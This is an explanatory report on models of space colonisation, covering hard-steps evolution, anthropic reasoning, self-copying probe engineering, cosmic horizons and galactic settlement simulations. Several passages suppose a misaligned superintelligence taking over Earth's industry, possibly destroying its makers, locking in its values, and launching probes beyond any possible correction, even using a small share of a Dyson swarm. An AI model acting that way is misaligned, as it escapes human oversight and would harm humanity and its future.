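# Models of space colonisation: how assumptions about extraterrestrial intelligence and misaligned AI change them

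## What these models describe and the ideas they share

Mathematical models of space colonisation estimate how often technological civilisations arise, how far they spread, and how much of the universe each ends up holding. Astronomers, economists and philosophers have worked on them since the 1970s. The early models covered only the Milky Way. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that travellers or self-copying probes could cross the galaxy in far less time than its age, and they took the absence of any here as evidence that no other technological species had arisen in the galaxy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) traces how later authors extended the argument to other galaxies, where the expansion of space slows anything that travels below the speed of light.

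In this report, an expanding civilisation is any lasting agent or society, biological or artificial, that keeps settling new star systems or galaxies. A quiet civilisation also has advanced technology, but it never expands far and is hard to detect. Humans have seen no sign of either. This is called the Fermi observation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

### The parts of a model

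Each model needs an account of how civilisations appear and how they expand, an observation to fit, and some measure of what is at stake.

Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, has the simplest appearance model. Every galaxy has the same small chance per billion years of producing an expanding civilisation, from some start date onward. He takes the start date from astronomy. Earth took about 4.5 billion years after it formed to produce a technological species. The star Kepler-444, which has five planets smaller than Earth, is about 11 billion years old, so small rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Adding the two figures gives a cautious start date of 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Leaving out the time before the first rocky planets gives 4.5 billion years.

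Other appearance models multiply many more terms together. In Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), the appearance rate depends on the number of rocky planets, when their stars formed, how long the planets stay habitable, and how hard it is for life there to reach our stage.

The expansion model is usually a sphere that grows at constant speed from the home galaxy. Its authors measure the sphere in comoving distance, which leaves out the stretching of space: two galaxies that merely drift apart with the cosmic expansion keep the same comoving distance between them. A front that moves through space at speed *u* covers a comoving distance of

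χ = ∫ *u* d*t* / *a*(*t*)

where *a*(*t*) is the scale of the universe relative to today. Because *a*(*t*) keeps growing, each later year buys a little less comoving distance than the year before, and the total approaches a finite limit. For anything that leaves Earth now, that limit marks the edge of the affectable universe, the region it could still reach.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), each expanding civilisation also stops where it meets a neighbour, and it keeps its territory unless another civilisation displaces it. Hanson and colleagues call these civilisations "grabby". In their model, expansion sets a deadline for new civilisations to appear, because none can arise in space that is already taken.

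Kipping estimates how much space is still empty at a given date by counting the civilisations that started early enough and close enough to have reached a typical galaxy by then. If the average count is *X*, chance leaves a fraction e^(−*X*) of galaxies untouched, which is 37% when *X* is 1 and 5% when *X* is 3. In a universe that did not expand, the part of *X* that comes from other galaxies would grow with the cube of the speed at which civilisations spread and the fourth power of the elapsed time. Three of those four powers come from the volume of the sphere each civilisation occupies, and the fourth comes from new civilisations continuing to start. Cosmic expansion weakens the dependence on time, but this part of *X* still grows with the cube of the speed.

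The models differ in the observation they try to fit. Kipping uses only the fact that humans exist in a region nobody has transformed. Cook runs his calculation twice, once on the fact that Earth is not inside anyone's territory and once on the stronger claim that no expanding civilisation is visible at all. The stronger claim rules out more, because a civilisation's light travels faster than its settlers. Settlers moving at half the speed of light have reached only one eighth of the volume that light from their departure has reached. But the stronger claim also requires that expanding civilisations visibly change the space they hold and that our telescopes would have detected the change.

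These models usually measure what is at stake in comoving volume, which can stand in for resources because matter is spread evenly enough on the largest scales. They can then estimate how much volume a civilisation from Earth would hold, and how much of it others would take if Earth sent nobody. Drawing moral conclusions from either figure requires a view about what the settlers would do with the space.

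### Three outcomes for Earth

Earth's future can go three ways. Its civilisation may never expand, because it dies out, chooses to stay or loses the means to leave. It may expand with aims compatible with human ones. Or a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans whose goals are not those its makers intended, may take control and expand instead. Cook notes in the Center on Long-Term Risk report that an unaligned AI could destroy the civilisation that built it and still settle the universe.

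An astronomer in another galaxy might be unable to tell human-compatible expansion from expansion by a misaligned superintelligence. Almost any large project takes matter and energy, so agents with very different aims have reason to gather both. Most of the energy ends up as waste heat, which would look much the same whatever the energy was used for. One infrared search for such heat, cited by Cook, covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

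The equations also leave out the aims of whatever is expanding. Kipping's inputs are a birth rate, a speed and a start date, and he requires only that a settled region stop producing observers like us. Cook even allows for false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light. It has no aims, but it fits the same formulas as a civilisation.

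Suppose a share *h* of civilisations like ours expand in pursuit of their own aims, and a share *m* produce a misaligned AI that expands. An empty sky limits *h* + *m*, but it gives no information about the split between them unless misaligned systems travel at a different speed or look different through telescopes, and nobody has observed either kind of expansion. The split largely determines how valuable the expansion is by human standards.

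Researchers also disagree about whether misaligned AI would prevent expansion or expand into space itself. If it would prevent expansion, it could be part of the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it rare for lifeless matter to lead to an expanding civilisation.

### Hard steps and the power law

Several appearance models rest on an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain and then dispute it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared when Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If the two timescales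 matched, it would be a coincidence. Carter favoured a third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. In that case, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

On this account, the slowness comes from hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions that life can attempt repeatedly but whose expected waiting time is much longer than the planet's habitable period. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) gives the condition as λ*t* ≪ 1, where λ is the rate of success and *t* is the habitable period.

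For one such step, the chance of success by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very nearly λ*t* when λ*t* is small. Twice the time gives twice the chance. For *n* steps that must happen in order, the chance is approximately

*P*(*t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ *t*ⁿ / *n*!

The product of rates and times is the chance that all *n* events fall inside the window, and the *n*! appears because they must happen in one particular order. The other factors are constant, so the chance of finishing by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Carter gave the same proportionality in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

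If each step takes 100 billion years on average, a planet habitable for 5 billion years has about a 5% chance of completing a single step, and a planet habitable for 10 billion years has about a 10% chance. If five steps are needed, the chances fall to about 2.6 in a billion and 83 in a billion. Doubling the habitable time therefore multiplies the chance by about 2 for one step and about 32 for five. A planet habitable for ten times as long would be roughly 100,000 times as likely to complete all five steps, as long as the steps stay hard over the longer period. The habitability of planets around small, long-lived stars therefore matters a great deal in models with several hard steps.

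The model also implies that, on the rare planets where all the hard steps succeed, each step takes about the same time on average, however much they differ in difficulty. When all *n* steps occur within the window, their times are distributed like *n* random points on a line, which divide it into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. Five steps in a window of 5.4 billion years, the length Hanson and colleagues use for Earth, should therefore come about 0.9 billion years apart on average.

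Mills and colleagues collected the most often proposed steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, which is close to the model's prediction. This isn't a demanding test, because random points on a line usually leave quite uneven gaps, so the model would also have fit a record with much less even gaps than Earth's.

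The mathematics has a better record in medicine. Hanson and colleagues point out that cancer researchers introduced the same model in 1953. A cell needs several mutations to turn cancerous, and each is very unlikely in any given cell within a lifetime, but a human body has some 30 trillion cells where they could occur. The timing of cancers follows the power law, and researchers sometimes use it to work out how many mutations a cancer needs. They can check the model against millions of cancer cases, but against only one evolutionary history.

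Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They propose that Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals or people, and that each became likely once the environment changed enough to allow it. Rising oxygen is an obvious candidate for such a change. Our late arrival would then reflect how slowly a planet's surface changes, and would no longer support Carter's inference that we are rare. They describe this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. In the formula, a fixed delay shortens the time available for hard steps. If delays fully explain our late arrival, *n* falls to zero and no power law remains. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to disasters that undo a step already taken, and find that these can sometimes speed up the transitions.

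A planet or lineage gets only one chance to pass a try-once step. Having the right chemistry at formation might be one such step. If a planet has a 1% chance of passing, all the chances above shrink by a factor of 100, but doubling the time still multiplies them by 2 or by 32. Try-once steps change how many civilisations there are but not when they appear, so the spacing of events in Earth's past can't reveal such a step, however severe it was.

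Humanity may still face some try-once steps before it can expand into space. Hanson and colleagues assume in their calculations that any remaining obstacles are either try-once steps or short delays. An AI that killed its makers and then never expanded into space would be a failed try-once step.

### Reasoning from our own existence

A model of this kind has to predict what observers see, and observers arise only where nobody has suppressed them. Even if expanding civilisations had filled nearly all of space, anyone at our stage would still be in one of the remaining gaps, and could not infer from the empty surroundings alone how rare such gaps were. Modellers therefore need a rule for drawing conclusions from our existence and what we observe. Two rules dominate the literature, and they conflict. The wording here follows *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011).

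Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), observers reason as if they were randomly selected from all possible observers. This raises the probability of worlds with more observers in our situation.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer starts with the ordinary probability of each world, then reasons as if they were randomly selected from some set of the observers who actually exist in it, called the reference class. This raises the probability of worlds where our situation is typical of that class.

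Suppose there are two possible worlds. World A contains 1 civilisation like ours and world B contains 100, all with exactly our evidence. Before taking our own existence into account, each world has a probability of one half. Each civilisation counts as one observer.

World B has 100 places where we could be and world A has one, so under SIA the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of world B, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

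Under SSA, with civilisations like ours as the reference class, every member of the class sees what we see in both worlds. Because the observation was certain in either world, the probability of World B stays at 50%.

SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If the class also includes 9,900 civilisations of some other sort, all in world B, a random member is certain to have our evidence in world A but has only a 1 in 100 chance of having it in world B. SSA then gives world B a probability of about 1%, while SIA still gives it 99%, since the extra civilisations are not in our situation. If both worlds instead contain 1,000 civilisations of the other sort, SSA gives world B about 98.9%, almost the same as SIA. Armstrong notes more generally that a large enough reference class moves SSA's answer towards SIA's in small problems like this one. Nobody has an agreed way to choose the class,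 and Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, says the problem has plagued the whole field.

Each rule also has a consequence that is hard to accept. In Nick Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, physics gives equal support to a universe with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. Relying on SIA, the philosopher concludes that the larger one is all but certain and will not let an experiment change his mind. SSA leads to the Doomsday argument, that we should expect extinction sooner than the physical risks suggest because we would be more typical of all humans if few were still to come. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, writes that SIA gives absurd results in the philosopher's case, but that the Doomsday argument is hard to refute without SIA.

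### From probabilities to choices

Even with the probability settled, it would be unclear what a civilisation should do, because the 100 civilisations in world B reason identically and will choose identically, and two decision theories disagree about whether that matters. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. One civilisation's choice does not cause a distant copy's choice, so the copy's behaviour gives it no reason to choose one way or the other. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes a civilisation should expect if it learned that it had performed them. If its choosing an act is strong evidence that its copies choose the same act, the results of their choices also count for or against that act.

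Suppose someone offers every civilisation in the toy case a coupon that pays 1 if world B is real. A buyer who cares equally about the winnings of all copies should pay up to these prices:

| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (civilisations like ours) | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| SIA | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

SSA with evidential theory gives the same price as SIA with causal theory. Armstrong observes that this equivalence holds quite generally, so nobody can infer an agent's anthropic rule from its behaviour alone. The bottom right figure looks like double counting, because the 100 copies enter once through the probability and again through the payoff.

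Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) does not require choosing between the two assumptions. An agent keeps the prior probabilities, accepts that all its copies will choose alike, and picks the policy with the best expected result by its own values. For a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, buying at price *x* has an expected value of ½ × 100(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, which is positive when *x* is below 100/101, or about 0.99. An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per head and counts only the copies, gains 1 − *x* in world B and loses *x* in world A, and so buys only below 0.50.

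These prices aren't probabilities, although they look like the SIA and SSA answers. Both buyers still think world B is 50% likely, but the total utilitarian pays more because a win there happens 100 times over. Armstrong offers ADT as a practical method and does not claim it is the ideal theory of choice. Its drawback is that two people with the same evidence and priors can rightly act as if they lived in different universes, because they value different things.

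The toy case needs one more adjustment for colonisation models, because the payoff in them is space. Cook weights each possible world by its prior probability and by the number of copies of us whose civilisations go on to expand. For a total utilitarian, Cook also weights it by the volume each of those civilisations would hold. Suppose all the civilisations in both worlds expand, and the 100 in world B divide a region that the one in world A would have had to itself. World B then has 100 times as many copies of us, but each decides how to use a hundredth as much space. These factors cancel, so the total utilitarian should give the two worlds equal weight after all.

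## Expansion with nobody else there: Armstrong and Sandberg, and Ord

The simplest colonisation model assumes that Earth has the only civilisation, so only engineering and the expansion of space limit how far it can spread. Two works from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute cover most of this case. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated the energy and time a civilisation would need to send probes to every galaxy it could reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how far away those galaxies can be.

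### From Mercury to four billion galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything nature already does and automate any task they can perform. The first assumption allows for self-copying machines and artificial intelligence, since cells copy themselves and brains think. The second lets Armstrong and Sandberg treat the scale of a project as a matter of time and energy.

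The project starts by taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors that catches most of the Sun's light. One square kilometre of solar panels powers a mine on the planet, a launcher throws the material into orbit, and a factory there turns half of it into collectors. Each new collector beams power back to the mine, so the digging speeds up. The calculation assumes that a third of the sunlight caught becomes usable power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and each batch takes five years to process and place. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough for a shell of iron half a millimetre thick at the planet's present distance from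 the Sun.

The swarm powers the launch of the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that copies itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg put its mass at 30 grams, including its AI. They support a small replicator with the example of an acorn, which weighs one gram and can build an oak tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design that would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

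Here the probes fly straight to each galaxy, because a longer flight through empty space takes more time but hardly any more energy. In earlier models, settlers usually hopped from star to star. A fixed launcher, such as a long row of magnetic coils, accelerates the probes, so they carry fuel only for braking. The replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies and a new swarm, and sends probes to the other stars. Two or three rounds would reach every star within range.

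Armstrong and Sandberg worked out four versions. The launch times below are how long the launcher would need the swarm's entire power output.

| Braking | Probe mass | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Range (billion light years) | Galaxies | Probes | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 t | 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
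| Fusion rocket | 15 t | 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which only works for the most distant galaxies.

Advanced automation is essential before and after launch. The mines and factories on Mercury have to multiply without a matching increase in human workers. The replicator has to find a landing site, extract materials from rock and build an entire industry without human guidance. Armstrong and Sandberg use "AI" loosely enough to include programmed cells and modified animal brains. They note that a crewed ship carrying a factory would also count as a self-copying probe, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes.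 Ord likewise thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. So even if humans stay in charge, machines would probably do most of the settling.

### Braking, dust and breakdowns

Braking limits the speed. A rocket can shed a speed of

Δ*v* = *c* tanh(*s* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁))

where *c* is the speed of light, *s* measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel, *m*₀ is the mass at launch and *m*₁ is the mass left after braking. For the fission rocket *s* is only about 0.04, so stopping from half the speed of light takes a launch mass about a million times the payload. Stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed would take 32 million tonnes.

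Armstrong and Sandberg concede that they are least conservative here, because they assume the fission rocket extracts 90% of its fuel's theoretical energy. Halving that figure multiplies the launch mass by about 300. The launch would then take about six days instead of half an hour, which is still short. But they also leave out ways to brake that need less fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

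Dust is the other weak point. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy Armstrong and Sandberg assign to a grenade blast, which is the most they assume a probe can survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

*R* = e^(*dAρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and *ρ* is the density of dangerous grains. The exponent is the expected number of fatal hits. It comes to about 3.4 for the longest journeys, so roughly one probe in 31 gets through, and the plan sends 40 to each galaxy. For the slower designs it sends two.

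Armstrong and Sandberg warn that ten times as much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies bound to ours by gravity. However, their formula suggests that the same 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough for a tenth of the distance, or 1.3 billion light years. That is far beyond the Virgo cluster, which is 50 million light years away, but reaching that far would take in only about a thousandth as many galaxies.

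The probe's shape looks like a bigger problem. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that every probe has a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. At the density of water, a 15-tonne fusion probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long. A more compact probe would hit far more grains, and sending two per galaxy would not be enough without good shielding. They mention a disposable shield that flies ahead and ionises incoming particles so that a magnetic field can deflect them, but their calculations do not rely on it.

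The redundancy formula also accounts only for collisions. A probe must still work after coasting for up to billions of years, which no machine has come close to doing. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a payload able to stay inert between stars could probably stay inert between galaxies too. This is a large extrapolation, but sending more probes could make up for independent breakdowns. If 99% of them failed this way, sending a hundred times as many would lengthen the fusion launch from six hours to 25 days. Extra probes would not help if they all shared a design fault.

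Ord considers shorter trips between neighbouring groups of galaxies. A craft would then have to last only millions of years, using some mix of tough construction, self-repair and spare copies. The expansion of space slows a coasting craft, but one that stops often can accelerate back to full speed each time. The fission probes in the table coast only 4 billion light years, about half the distance they would cover at a steady half of light speed. Maintaining that speed would therefore let them reach about eight times the volume. Shorter trips would also require many more generations of copying.

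### The size of the affectable universe

In the standard cosmological model, dark energy fills space at constant density and makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Galaxies bound together by gravity stay together, but in the long run the distances between separate groups double about every 12 billion years. Each doubling halves the comoving distance that light covers in a year. If this steady doubling had already begun, light leaving Earth would cover 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and so on, for a total of 17.3 billion. Space is currently expanding somewhat faster than this, which lowers the total to Ord's figure of 16.5 billion light years.

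A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies. It is under 5% of the volume we can observe, because light from the early universe has reached us from matter that is now 46.4 billion light years away. Armstrong and Sandberg get only 4.1 billion galaxies, partly because they count only the bright ones and their probes slow down.

Speed matters more than any other engineering choice. At a steady fraction *f* of light speed, the reachable radius is multiplied by *f* and the volume by *f*³, so probes at 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the volume reachable at light speed. A craft slower than about 0.2% of light speed might never leave the Milky Way.

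The radius of 16.5 billion light years also depends on dark energy staying constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy with a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if the density never changes. Ord reported in 2021 that the best estimates put *w* within about 10% of −1. For a fixed *w*, the density of dark energy is proportional to *a*^(−3(1+*w*)), where *a* is the scale of the universe. If Ord's other parameters stay the same, *w* = −0.9 would give a radius of about 19.4 billion light years and about 1.6 times the standard volume. With *w* = −1.1, the radius would be 14.3 billion light years and the volume about two thirds of the standard one.

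If *w* is below −1 and stays there, the expansion of the universe eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip". If *w* is above −1/3, the expansion stops accelerating and there is no limit to the number of galaxies a probe could reach.

The size of the affectable universe depends on how space expands from now on, but telescopes measure only dark energy's past effects. Evidence that dark energy had been weakening would therefore suggest a larger reachable volume only if dark energy did not strengthen again. An unlimited reach would also undermine the assumption that Earth is alone because, as Ord observes, any non-zero chance of other civilisations means ours would eventually meet some in a large enough universe.

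### What waiting costs

The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction of volume lost each year is three times the fraction of radius lost, or 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion per year. Cook's Center on Long-Term Risk report gives 0.0000019% for a century's delay, which agrees. Cook adds that the loss of useful volume might be zero, because stars clump into galaxies and galaxies into clusters.

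| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would be left. These proportions are Ord's and hold for most speeds, because slower travel shrinks both what is lost and what remains. Even with the 11,400-year launch in the earlier table, only about two millionths of the total would be lost.

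Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the proportion lost matters, rather than the number. On that view, a year's delay is worth it if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what the civilisation goes on to do, by one part in 5 billion.

Delaying the expansion matters far less than who controls it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an expansion from Earth has aims compatible with human ones, and that it has no value if it doesn't. A century's delay is justified if it raises that chance to 50.000001%. Raising it to 51% would justify a delay of about 100 million years.

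This comparison covers only lost space. If each century of waiting also brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from some other cause, the expected loss from that risk is about 5,000 times the loss from the reduced volume. Whether to wait therefore depends almost entirely on whether waiting makes the outcome safer. People who discount the distant future, or who care most about those who would die in the meantime, may weigh the delay differently.

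Stars also burn fuel while a civilisation waits. Ord points out that less than 0.1% of their mass will ever leave as starlight. Dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation able to do that would lose only a small share of its available energy to starlight.

### The same galaxies with different aims

A misaligned superintelligence that took over Earth's industry would have the same Sun, rockets and cosmic horizon as humans. It might leave earlier, which would barely change the volume it could reach, or travel faster, which could matter more. With similar technology, it would settle roughly the same space as humans would but use it for something else.

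If *V* is the reachable volume, and each unit of it is worth 1 under human-compatible aims and *u* under the AI's aims, then human-compatible expansion is worth *V*, AI takeover is worth *uV*, and extinction without a successor is worth 0. If the AI fills the galaxies with things of no value, *u* is 0 and takeover is as bad as extinction. This equality also depends on Earth being alone, since other civilisations could settle the space that an extinct humanity left empty. Takeover would be better than extinction if the AI made something partly worth having, and worse if it created suffering on such a scale that *u* was negative.

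The aims present at launch could last a very long time. Armstrong and Sandberg note that direct flights leave few generations of copying between the original civilisation and its furthest colonies, so goals have little opportunity to drift. Cook expects that the values of an advanced AI might be locked in. Distance makes later correction even harder. Ord calculates that nothing sent further than 8.2 billion light years can ever return or report back, even at light speed, so whoever launched the probes could never respond to what happened there. That distance is half the radius of the affectable universe, so about seven eighths of the affectable region's volume lies beyond it.

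An AI also would not need to control the whole civilisation. With a thousandth of the swarm's output, it could power the fusion launch in about 250 days. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that space enthusiasts, religious groups or dissidents might launch their own probes, and that a dominant group might send "police probes" ahead to stop them. The same reasoning applies to an AI that controlled only a small part of the swarm.

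If expansion is this easy, it is odd that nobody seems to have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg used their equations to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. They found about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed.

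## What the silent sky shows: Hart, galactic settlement simulations, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord

The absence of visitors is a puzzle even if nobody can travel between galaxies. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, considered only the Milky Way and ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light. He started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth today. Fact A is only part of the Fermi observation, which also includes the failure of telescopes to find anyone elsewhere. His argument runs as follows:

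1. Suppose that other technological civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way.
2. At least some of them would have set out to settle other stars.
3. Settlers can cross the galaxy in a small part of its age, so they would have reached Earth by now.
4. Nobody is here.
5. So no other civilisation has arisen, or at most a few that never travelled.

Hart defended this by ruling out other explanations of Fact A. A trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, would take 88 years at a tenth of light speed, but he thought suspended animation, longer lives or ships that house several generations could deal with that. The amount of fuel also looked manageable. At that speed, a ship's kinetic energy is equivalent to about 0.5% of its mass, and fusing hydrogen into helium releases energy equivalent to about 0.7% of the fuel's mass. If a third of that energy goes into moving the ship, the ship and its fuel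 together must weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. Braking multiplies the total by 3.14 again, so the ship sets off with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

To estimate the crossing time, Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, whose colonies would then send out their own. The frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each colony paused for as long as a voyage takes. Settlers could still be on their way only if they had left within the last 2 million years. Since the galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, it would then have gone about 5,000 periods of that length without a space-travelling species before two, the settlers and humans, appeared almost together.

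Many other explanations rely on motives: aliens prefer contemplation, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep Earth as a nature reserve. Hart objected that any such explanation would have to hold for every species at every time, since a culture that stays at home for a thousand years may change its mind later.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that the sky is silent because no intelligent species can sustain exponential growth. But a civilisation with a stable population might settle other stars as insurance against disaster at home. Scharf (2019), in *Galactic Extremism*, points out that the Mongols, Romans and British built empires for reasons other than a lack of room.

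### A settled galaxy with empty stars

Later calculations disagreed about the crossing time. In 1978, Eric Jones found that the frontier would advance at about 6% of the ships' speed. William Newman and Carl Sagan reproduced his result in 1981 but argued that the populations of long-lived civilisations would grow so slowly that the crossing could take longer than the age of the galaxy. Both calculations treated the stars as fixed.

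*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) simulates settlement among moving stars. Each settled system sends probes to suitable systems within range, and each new settlement does the same. The standard probe has a range of 10 light years and travels at 1% of light speed. Stars near the Sun drift at about 30 kilometres per second, and there are about 0.0023 of them per cubic light year. Only a fraction *f* of systems are suitable, and the "Aurora effect" is the possibility that this fraction is small. It is named after a novel in which settlers reach a habitable planet and find that they cannot live there.

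On average, a settlement has about 9.6*f* suitable systems within range. If all systems are suitable, it has nearly ten targets. If only 3% are, the average is 0.29, and three quarters of settlements have no target at all. With fixed stars, the expansion would stall. With moving stars, a settlement only has to wait until a suitable system drifts into range, which takes

1 / (π*fρd*²*v*)

years on average, where *ρ* is the density of stars, *d* the probe's range and *v* the speed of the stars. For *f* = 3%, this comes to about 460,000 years.

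The stars also carry their settlements around the galaxy. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second, fast enough to cross the Milky Way in 300 million years however slow the probes are. Filling the galaxy wouldn't take much longer. One settlement has to double about 36 times to reach 100 billion, so the galaxy is old enough for this to have happened unless each doubling takes more than 270 million years. This supports Hart's claim about crossing times, even for ships no faster than today's interplanetary probes.

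The result that helps explain the silence comes from letting settlements die. A settlement counts as dead once it can no longer launch probes, whether because of extinction, exhausted resources or a permanent loss of interest. Let *X* be the settled share of suitable systems, *T* the average wait before a settlement can send a probe to another suitable system, and *S* the average lifetime of a settlement. Then

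d*X*/d*t* = *X*(1 − *X*)/*T* − *X*/*S*

The first term counts new settlements, which become rarer as the empty systems fill up, and the second counts deaths. The two balance when *X* = 1 − *T*/*S*. If *S* is shorter than *T*, settlements die before they can reproduce and the galaxy empties.

With *f* = 3% and a lifetime of a million years, a quarter of settlements have a suitable neighbour in range from the start, which brings the average wait down to about 350,000 years. The formula then gives a settled share of 65%. If Earth is one of the suitable systems that are empty today, the chance that it has been empty for at least a time *t* is e^(−*tX*/*T*). For a million years that is about 15%, while Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give roughly 10%. So Earth could go a million years without being settled, even in a galaxy with billions of settlements, without an extraordinary coincidence.

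Chance clusters of suitable systems make long gaps more likely. In some runs, settlements died so quickly that, according to the formula, none should have survived. Yet groups of neighbouring systems kept resettling one another while the regions between them stayed empty. In one such run, a system had an 89% chance of going at least a million years without being settled.

However, the million-year period reflects how long the simulations ran, and geologists might detect settlements older than that. In the 3% example, the chance of a 10-million-year gap is only about 6 in a billion. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues reply that Earth's rocks would almost certainly preserve no trace of a settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended 4 billion years ago. Their explanation therefore works best if earlier settlers left no trace, or if Earth lies in one of the empty regions between clusters.

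### One persistent expander

These calculations assume that every settlement has the same average lifetime and technology. If even one lineage builds settlements that never die, *S* has no limit and the settled share rises to 100%. No settled system becomes empty again, so Earth would have to have escaped settlement since the frontier first passed. If the frontier passed a billion years ago, the exponent in the 3% example is about −2,900, and the chance that Earth escaped is effectively zero.

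The Aurora effect would also disappear if expanders were less selective about where they settled. The replicators that Armstrong and Sandberg describe need only an asteroid or a lifeless planet, so nearly every system would be suitable. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that they left out variation between settlements and that the fastest expanders would probably dominate. Scharf, who worked on the simulations, suggests that zealots or empire-builders might cross interstellar space even if most of their species had no wish to.

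The more civilisations there are, the more this undermines the patchy-settlement explanation. If each has an independent chance *p* of producing a persistent expander, the chance that none of *N* does so is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, that is about 90% for 100 civilisations and about 0.005% for 10,000. Patchy settlement can therefore explain the silence if civilisations are few, or if all of them face the same obstacle.

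The energy needed for interstellar travel could be such an obstacle. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate that sending a ship with 10,000 people at 5% of light speed would take about as much energy as a civilisation of 900 billion people produces in six years. That might deter every civilisation that has to send living crews, but not one that can send a small replicator. Misaligned AI could be another shared obstacle, but only if it almost always destroyed its makers and never spread into space itself.

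Expanders might also fill the galaxy but deliberately avoid inhabited planets. They would then be absent from Earth but have technology around many other stars, and some of it might be detectable.

### Searches for galaxy-wide energy use

Solar collectors at about room temperature would give off their waste heat in the mid-infrared, so astronomers look for stars and galaxies that are brighter than expected at those wavelengths. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures*, a 2018 workshop report, describes two such searches within the Milky Way. One checked 545 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years and found no nearly complete Dyson swarms, and the other found no good candidate among 11,000 infrared sources across the sky.

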